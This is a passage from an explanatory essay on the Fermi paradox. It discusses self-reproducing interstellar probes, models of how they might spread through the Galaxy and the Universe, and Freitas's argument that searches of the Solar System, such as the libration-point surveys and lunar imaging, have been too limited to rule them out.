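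Engineers have since proposed more specific controls. *The prospect of von Neumann probes* (2022), an editorial on the debate between Sagan and Tipler, describes a counter modelled on the limit that stops most animal cells from dividing indefinitely. When the count runs out, the machine's memory degrades and a virus corrupts its control network. The editorial estimates that probes could colonize the Galaxy in 24 generations, so the limit could be low. But cancer cells get round the biological limit, and according to the editorial, a probe would need several layers of protection that nobody has worked out yet. *Technosignatures* also proposes error-correcting codes to stop mutations building up. These measures would make runaway copying less likely, which makes it harder to believe that every civilization would refuse to build probes.

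### One exception is enough

Even if most civilizations are prudent, a single careless or confident one could fill the Galaxy. Centauri Dreams attributes this point to David Brin, who called it the principle of non-exclusiveness. Hart had argued in the same way about lack of interest. The force of the objection depends on how many civilizations there have been. If there have been *K*, and each independently has a chance *q* of launching self-reproducing probes, the chance that none has done so is

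(1 − *q*)^*K*

With *q* at 1%, this is about 37% for a hundred civilizations, but less than one in 20,000 for a thousand. So prudence can explain an empty Solar System if civilizations are few, but it has to be almost perfect if there have been millions, as Sagan hoped. The choices might not be independent, because a danger obvious to any civilization capable of building the machine would discourage all of them. But a reader of Centauri Dreams remarked that the danger of nuclear weapons did not stop humans from building tens of thousands.

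Sagan and Newman's answer to exceptions was that other civilizations would destroy the machines. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, describes their suggestion of probes that prey on self-reproducing probes. Duncan Forgan tested this idea in a 2019 model, and Universe Today's *Maybe Self-Replicating Robot Probes are Destroying Each Other* reported it as a possible reason why we see no self-reproducing probes. But according to Kipping's summary, Forgan found that predators do not, in general, meaningfully reduce the number of probes.

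The standard equations for predators and prey, named after Lotka and Volterra, show why. Predators multiply while prey is plentiful, then starve as it becomes scarce, which lets the prey recover. *Technosignatures* applies them to probes and finds that the two populations rise and fall in cycles, with a period of

*T* = 2π √(*τ*₁*τ*₂)

where *τ*₁ and *τ*₂ are the times that prey and predators take to reproduce. Neither dies out.

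This reply works well against predators that evolve from ordinary probes and depend on them for material. It works less well against Sagan and Newman's argument, because patrols maintained by a civilization would not need their targets for material and could destroy every last one. But patrols that protected the whole Galaxy would have to be stationed throughout it, and we would then have to explain why we haven't noticed them.

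Sagan and Newman also suggested that probes might have deliberately bypassed the Solar System because intelligence was evolving here. Tipler replied to ideas of this kind that the first visitors would probably have come when Earth had only single-celled life, and would have had no reason to hide. He argued that they would have left the asteroid belt full of debris. There is a separate dispute over whether anyone has searched well enough to rule out such debris.

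### Slow and patchy spread

Perhaps probes were launched but never got this far. Newman and Sagan argued in 1981 that colonization would spread like a diffusing gas, and Drake (1985) listed this among the reasons we might see no visitors. In such models, settlers move on when their region becomes crowded, so the speed of the frontier depends mostly on population growth and much less on the speed of the ships.

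Geoffrey Landis proposed a model of patchier colonization in 1998, using percolation theory, which describes how a liquid seeps through a porous material. Each colony can reach only a limited number of neighbouring stars and has a fixed chance of settling them. If that chance is below a critical value, the spread stops. Slightly above it, colonization continues, but colonies that don't settle other stars block it in places, leaving large empty regions that could include the Solar System.

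Jonathan Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2019) added the motion of the stars, which carries settled systems into new neighbourhoods, and gave settlements a limited lifetime. Their model can produce clusters of inhabited systems with unvisited regions between them, even though settlement spreads quickly across the Galaxy. Some gaps arise because not every world is worth settling. Kipping thinks this effect is probably much weaker for machines, which need raw material rather than a pleasant climate.

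*Technosignatures* makes a broader version of the same objection. Settlement models describe populations that move when they run out of room, whereas an exploring probe moves on because that is its task. In one model the paper discusses, civilizations collapse after 8,000 years of exponential growth, having spread no more than 300 light-years even at nearly the speed of light. Such a collapse would not stop probes already on their way, since they don't depend on their makers' survival.

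Probes don't need habitable planets or population pressure to spread, but parts of Landis's argument still apply to them. They may have a maximum range, and some will break down. The chain dies out if each probe leaves fewer than one working descendant on average. But if each leaves several, and neighbouring probes can fill in for those that fail, large gaps are much less likely to last. Colonists may also choose to stay where they are, while a probe is less likely to stop spreading unless copying errors have changed its program. Patchy spread could therefore plausibly explain the absence of settlers, but it is a less convincing explanation for the absence of reliable probes.

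Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, proposes that expansion would be deliberately restrained. Artificial intelligence would run the industry that builds the probes and would treat uncontrolled copying as a major risk. Ten-kilogram probes would cross to nearby stars at 1% of the speed of light, and each success would lead to two or three more, producing between a million and a billion small outposts within a few million years. Ivliev thinks that even these quiet probes should have reached us, and that their absence suggests no old civilization within reach got that far. But he also expects the probes to be hard to notice, and if he is right, failing to notice any is only weak evidence that they are absent.

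### From the Galaxy to the Universe

If probes can cross a galaxy, they might cross to the next one. Kipping calculated how rare their launches must be for most of the Universe to have escaped. In his model, self-spreading "infections" arise at random at a rate *λ* per galaxy, beginning at a chosen time after the Big Bang. Each then expands as a sphere at a constant speed, slowed in effect by the expansion of the Universe. The fraction of galaxies filled by today is

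*f* = 1 − exp(−*kλ*)

where *kλ* is the average number of infections that would have started in a given galaxy or reached it. The exponential is the chance that the actual number is zero. The constant *k* grows roughly as the cube of the speed, because a faster wave can arrive from a larger volume.

If only about one galaxy in a million had ever launched such a wave at a tenth of the speed of light, half the Universe would be filled by now, assuming launches were possible from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. If the earliest launches came at 7.3 billion years, one galaxy in 240,000 would be needed. Near the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough. Ten times as many launches would fill 99.9% of the Universe rather than half, so only a narrow range of launch rates would leave it partly filled.

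These numbers make Sagan and Newman's appeal to prudence harder to defend, since prudence would have to hold across millions of galaxies. But the calculation also requires more of the probes than Tipler's does. At a tenth of the speed of light, the trip to Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, takes about 25 million years. The probes must survive such flights, never stop spreading, and leave no region where new observers can arise.

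That last condition leads to an anthropic objection, which starts from the fact that we can only observe places where observers exist. If filled regions contain no observers like us, we were bound to find ourselves in an unfilled one. An infinite Universe that is 99.999% filled still has gaps, and everyone in them sees an empty sky. Kipping accepts that our being in a gap is weak evidence about *f* if we reason as though we were picked at random from the observers who actually exist.

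A different rule, called the self-indication assumption, gives more weight to possible universes that contain more observers. Kipping supposes that observers arise in proportion to *λ*, because a universe good at producing technological species will also produce more infections. The number of observers left is then proportional to

*λ* exp(−*kλ*)

This is largest when *kλ* = 1, which means a universe about 63% filled. So this rule favours a universe in which such waves occur and have already filled most of it, while the first rule leaves the question open. Philosophers have not settled which rule is right, and the 63% figure also depends on Kipping's assumption that observers and infections become more common together.

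The objection works only for machines that prevent observers from arising. Tipler's explorers could build their copies from asteroids and leave living planets alone, so we could have evolved in a Galaxy full of them. Our existence therefore doesn't guarantee that the Solar System is free of such probes, and if there are none here, their absence is still evidence that nobody sent them.

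## Freitas's reply and the searches for probes in the Solar System

Freitas denied that anyone knew the probes were absent. In *Extraterrestrial Intelligence in the Solar System* (1983), Freitas set aside UFO reports as unconvincing and argued that astronomers had examined far too little of the Solar System to tell. *There Is No Fermi Paradox* (1985) added the logical objection that "not observed" does not entail "absent", which has held up less well than the argument about evidence.

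### The logical objection

Freitas set out his opponents' argument in four lines:

1. If extraterrestrials exist, they are probably here.
2. If they are here, we have probably observed them.
3. We have not observed them.
4. Therefore they are not here, and therefore they do not exist.

The deduction would be valid without the word "probably", but it fails because probable things sometimes don't happen. If a friend is in town she will probably call, but her silence doesn't prove that she is away. Freitas (1984) gave a popular version in *Fermi's Paradox*, applying the same reasoning to lemmings. One pair could have 134 million descendants in three years, and lemmings travel hundreds of miles, so they should be all around us. Freitas had never seen one, so by this reasoning lemmings cannot exist.

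The joke works because we have plenty of other evidence for lemmings, which we lack for extraterrestrials. And although the friend's silence proves nothing, it does make it less likely that she is in town. Freitas rejected this probabilistic repair too, on the grounds that there are no statistics on extraterrestrials and any probabilities would be guesses. That is a fair complaint about the size of the effect, but not about its direction. Suppose that if other civilizations exist, there is a chance *h* that their probes are here, and that if probes are here, a search has a chance *d* of finding them. A search that finds nothing then multiplies the odds that other civilizations exist by

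1 − *hd*

which is below one whenever *h* and *d* are above zero.

If we assume, purely for illustration, that the odds are even that other civilizations exist and that *h* is 90%, a search with a 10% chance of finding a probe would lower the probability of other civilizations from 50% to about 48% if it found nothing. If the search had a 90% chance, the probability would fall to about 16%. Freitas was therefore right that we learn almost nothing from a poor search, but we would learn a lot from a good one. If civilizations seldom send probes, so that *h* is only 10%, even a perfect search that found nothing would lower the probability only to about 47%.

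Freitas had used this kind of reasoning himself. In 1983 he concluded that civilizations that visibly exploit whole galaxies must be very rare or nonexistent, since we see no sign of them. That inference is sensible because such civilizations would be hard to miss. The strongest point in his reply is that we could easily have missed a small probe, which undermines the second line of the argument, that we would probably have observed any visitors.

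### How much had anyone examined?

Freitas (1983), in *If They Are Here, Where Are They?*, expected a probe to be between one and ten metres across. He reasoned that it would need a telescope able to detect intelligent activity on Earth from a distant orbit and an antenna for reporting home, and that it would have to be large enough to survive meteoroid impacts for 100,000 to a million years. He saw no point in looking for probes meant to attract our attention, which we would have noticed, or for probes that an advanced civilization had hidden. That left probes whose makers did not care whether we found them.

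Freitas estimated that the best telescopes of the time could detect a motionless, mirror-bright, ten-metre object out to about one astronomical unit (AU), the distance from the Earth to the Sun, if it faced the right way. A sphere of that radius contains about four cubic AU, while one enclosing Pluto's orbit contains about 260,000. Real probes would be harder to see, and he concluded that at least 99.999% of orbital space was unexplored for objects of this size.

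In 1985 Freitas estimated that 99.96% of the Solar System's surface area was unexamined, all but 50 million of 130 billion square kilometres. Both areas are misleading, because nearly all of the 130 billion is the cloud tops of the four giant planets, where nothing could land, and nearly all of the 50 million is on Earth. Counting only solid ground beyond Earth barely changes the percentage. By his estimates for the Moon and Mars, people had examined about half a million of roughly 1.1 billion square kilometres, which leaves about 99.95% unexamined.

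Freitas expected a probe looking for life to park near the Earth, most plausibly between 70,000 and 326,000 kilometres away, in orbit around the Moon, or near the libration points. Percentages like these, which measure our ignorance properly only if a probe is equally likely to be anywhere, were therefore misleading in his view. About 90% of the region around the Earth had not been examined to any useful limit, but astronomers could fill this gap. He calculated that the wide-field Schmidt telescope at Palomar, using 3% of its time for two years per region, would have a 99% chance of finding an object with a radius of three to five metres in any of these regions except the one around the Earth, where the limit was about 40 metres.

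### The libration-point searches

Freitas and Valdes had already begun searching for probes. The Earth and Moon have five libration points, where an object can stay in a fixed position relative to both bodies. L4 and L5 each form an equilateral triangle with the Earth and Moon, L1 and L2 lie on either side of the Moon, and L3 is on the opposite side of the Earth from the Moon. The Sun's gravity makes L4 and L5 unstable. In one calculation, an object starting at rest at L4 left the Earth–Moon system after 579 days. Larger orbits around these two points are stable, though, and Freitas and Valdes thought these orbits might be natural meeting places, like the obvious frequency that radio astronomers look for when deciding where to listen.

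Freitas and Valdes made their first search with a 30-inch telescope at Leuschner Observatory in California, and reported it in *A Search for Natural or Artificial Objects* (1980). In August and September 1979 they took 81 photographs around L4 and L5, sampling squares of sky two degrees across, and nine more of a star cluster for calibration. They guided the telescope along the predicted orbits and moved it slightly halfway through each exposure, so that a real object would leave a double image, unlike a flaw in the film. They found nothing down to about 14th magnitude, the brightness of an object the size of the space station Skylab with the Moon's reflectivity. They called the search preliminary, and a probe of the size Freitas expected could easily have escaped it.

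The second search was much better. Valdes and Freitas (1983) describe it in *A Search for Objects near the Earth-Moon Lagrangian Points*. Between February 1981 and March 1982, they exposed 137 photographic plates with the 61-centimetre Burrell Schmidt telescope at Kitt Peak, Arizona. They also searched the Sun-Earth L2 point, which is about four times as far away as the Moon.

| Region | Sky covered | Faintest detectable magnitude | Smallest detectable object, at the Moon's reflectivity |
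|---|---|---|---|
| L5 | 60° × 5° | 17–19 | 1–3 m |
| L4 | 48° × 5° | 17–19 | 1–3 m |
| L3 | 25° × 13° | 17–19 | 1–3 m |
| Around the Moon (L1 and L2) | 15° × 24° | 10–18 | 3–30 m, or about twice that if moving with the Moon |
| Sun–Earth L2 | 14° × 14° | 14–16 | 20–40 m |

Both men examined every plate through a microscope and found no objects at the libration points, only ordinary asteroids in the background. This is evidence against probes of the expected size around L4 and L5, but it is incomplete. The strip of sky they searched was about half as tall as the region where Freitas thought a probe might be, and the method worked only for a limited range of speeds.

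It may also apply only to working probes. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2011), in *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System*, think the pressure of sunlight would push an object of one to ten metres out of such an orbit unless it had an engine. Freitas had calculated that sunlight makes little difference to anything larger than about 20 centimetres. If Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu are right, a probe that broke down long ago would have drifted away, so we can infer little from its absence from these orbits.

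### Coverage today

Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu also turned Freitas's complaint into a calculation. Suppose that a region is as likely as not to contain a probe, and that people have searched a fraction *f* of it finely enough to see one. If they have found nothing, the probability that the region is empty is

1 / (2 − *f*)

They put *f* at 0.7 or more for the Earth, which gives at least a 75% chance that no probe is here. For the Moon they put it at no more than 0.5, which gives at most about 65%. They put it at no more than 0.1 for Mars and no more than 0.001 for the asteroid belt and beyond, so the probability for those places stays close to 50%. The even starting odds are arbitrary, and applying them separately to each place makes probes seem rather likely overall, so the differences between places are more informative than the percentages.

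Spacecraft have since improved the maps. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, list a resolution of half a metre for the Moon and one metre for about 1% of Mars. The best global maps of Mars have a resolution of 100 metres, those of Venus a kilometre, and those of many outer moons several kilometres. If the whole Moon counts as photographed, pictures sharp enough to show a probe now cover about 3.5% of the solid ground beyond Earth, up from about 0.05% in 1985.

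Vidal and colleagues note, however, that nobody has yet searched the lunar images systematically, though machine-learning programs have picked out the Apollo 15 landing site. For this reason they call Hart and Tipler's inference flawed. They also expect interstellar probes to be small and light, and if many are well under a metre across, even the lunar images are too coarse to show them. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu point out that a ten-metre spacecraft and a ten-metre boulder look much alike from lunar orbit, so they suggest checking for odd temperatures or minerals as well.

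Some astronomers think old photographic plates may show objects that orbited the Earth before the first artificial satellite. Vidal and colleagues describe nine points of light on a Palomar plate from 12 April 1950, seven years before that satellite, that are absent from plates taken half an hour earlier and six days later. Beatriz Villarroel's group has suggested that such flashes could be sunlight glinting off objects in orbit, and reported in 2025 that fewer of them occur inside the Earth's shadow, where there is no direct sunlight to reflect. Other astronomers suspect flaws in the photographic emulsion, and in 2026 Watters and colleagues challenged the shadow result. The old plates alone are unlikely to settle the matter, since nobody can photograph the sky of 1950 again.

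Villarroel, Watters and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Effective Search for Extraterrestrial Probes in the Solar System*, looked for objects shining inside the Earth's shadow. Satellites and debris reflect no direct sunlight there, so a bright object near the Earth must be producing its own light. They used images from the Zwicky Transient Facility, an automated sky survey in California. Of 11,029 brief flashes recorded between 2019 and 2022, 262 lay in the shadow. A manual check left one case of real interest, an uncatalogued object that appeared in three images on 11 February 2021. It moved about six times as fast as a typical main-belt asteroid, and its next predicted position fell in a gap between detectors. It may well be an asteroid passing near the Earth, beyond the tip of the shadow and therefore sunlit. The method can't detect a dead or dark probe near the Earth, so finding nothing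 would be evidence only against probes that emit light.

### What a factory would leave behind

A self-reproducing probe has to mine and build, so it might leave larger traces than a probe that only parks. Tipler expected old visits to have left debris throughout the asteroid belt. Freitas replied that a visitor building ten copies of REPRO would need only 100 million tonnes of material, the mass of one asteroid 400 metres wide. Building a probe for every star in the Galaxy would take about the mass of Ceres, the largest asteroid, and he doubted that we would notice even that loss.

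But Freitas counted only the finished probes and their fuel. At the mining rate he gave for REPRO, the factory would dig up about 60 billion tonnes of ore for each copy, or 600 billion for ten, about 6,000 times the mass he counted. The waste would fill roughly 200 cubic kilometres. A more efficient factory would leave much less, but mines like REPRO's would be far more conspicuous than Freitas suggested.

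Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, argues in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* that a machine that must make everything it needs would recycle nearly all its materials and repair or reuse old equipment. Chemical processing of asteroids would leave clays and other minerals that also form naturally. Mining scars would be hard to recognize, because many asteroids are already loose piles of rubble. Porcelain insulators would be unmistakable, but a machine that wastes so little might leave none. If a Daedalus-type ship able to stop at its target had taken its helium-3 fuel from Jupiter, we would have to measure the gas there to about one part in a trillion to notice.

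Ellery thinks the Moon is a better base than the asteroids, because its gravity makes materials easier to handle and its crust contains thorium for nuclear reactors. In his scenario, a ten-tonne seed grows into 1.5 million factory modules in six and a half years and uses three trillion watts, about as much electricity as the whole Earth uses. The reactors would turn thorium into uranium-233 and split the uranium, producing neodymium-144 and barium-137. Unusual ratios of thorium to these isotopes could reveal an ancient reactor, much as missing uranium-235 revealed a natural one that ran 1.8 billion years ago at Oklo in Gabon.

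Ellery expects the signature to be widespread, but his figures suggest that it would be patchy. The factories would burn about 4,000 tonnes of thorium a year, so a thousand years of operation would use less than a millionth of the Moon's supply. Finding the signature would probably require sensitive measurements close to where the waste ended up.

He also proposes that a probe might have buried a gift on the Moon in exchange for the resources it took, perhaps a machine that can build any other machine. The gift might lie among metal-rich asteroid fragments, where only a species already mining the Moon would find it. This idea is much more speculative than the reactor idea, since it depends on aliens having a particular notion of fair trade, and no existing survey could rule it out.

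A working factory should be easier to find than a silent parked probe. Freitas expected it to be 100 metres to a kilometre across, and amateur telescopes could detect its rockets as they launched new probes. But it might operate for only about a thousand years. Ellery sees no industrial remains on the Moon, and notes that small impacts would bury any in about 40 to 80 million years on average, or up to 300 million for some materials. If a factory was equally likely to have been built at any time in the Moon's 4.5 billion years, there is a 1–2% chance that it is recent enough to be visible, or about 7% using the 300-million-year limit. The lack of visible remains is therefore good evidence against a recent lunar factory but weak evidence against an ancient one.

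The Solar System may also never have had a factory. Freitas thought it most likely that civilizations would build their factories in uninhabited systems and send only nonreproducing probes to systems with life, which would leave no mines or reactor waste to find here. A nonreproducing probe could have come from a nearby factory built by machines from the other side of the Galaxy, so its type would be a poor guide to how far away its makers live, which Valdes and Freitas had hoped to infer from it.
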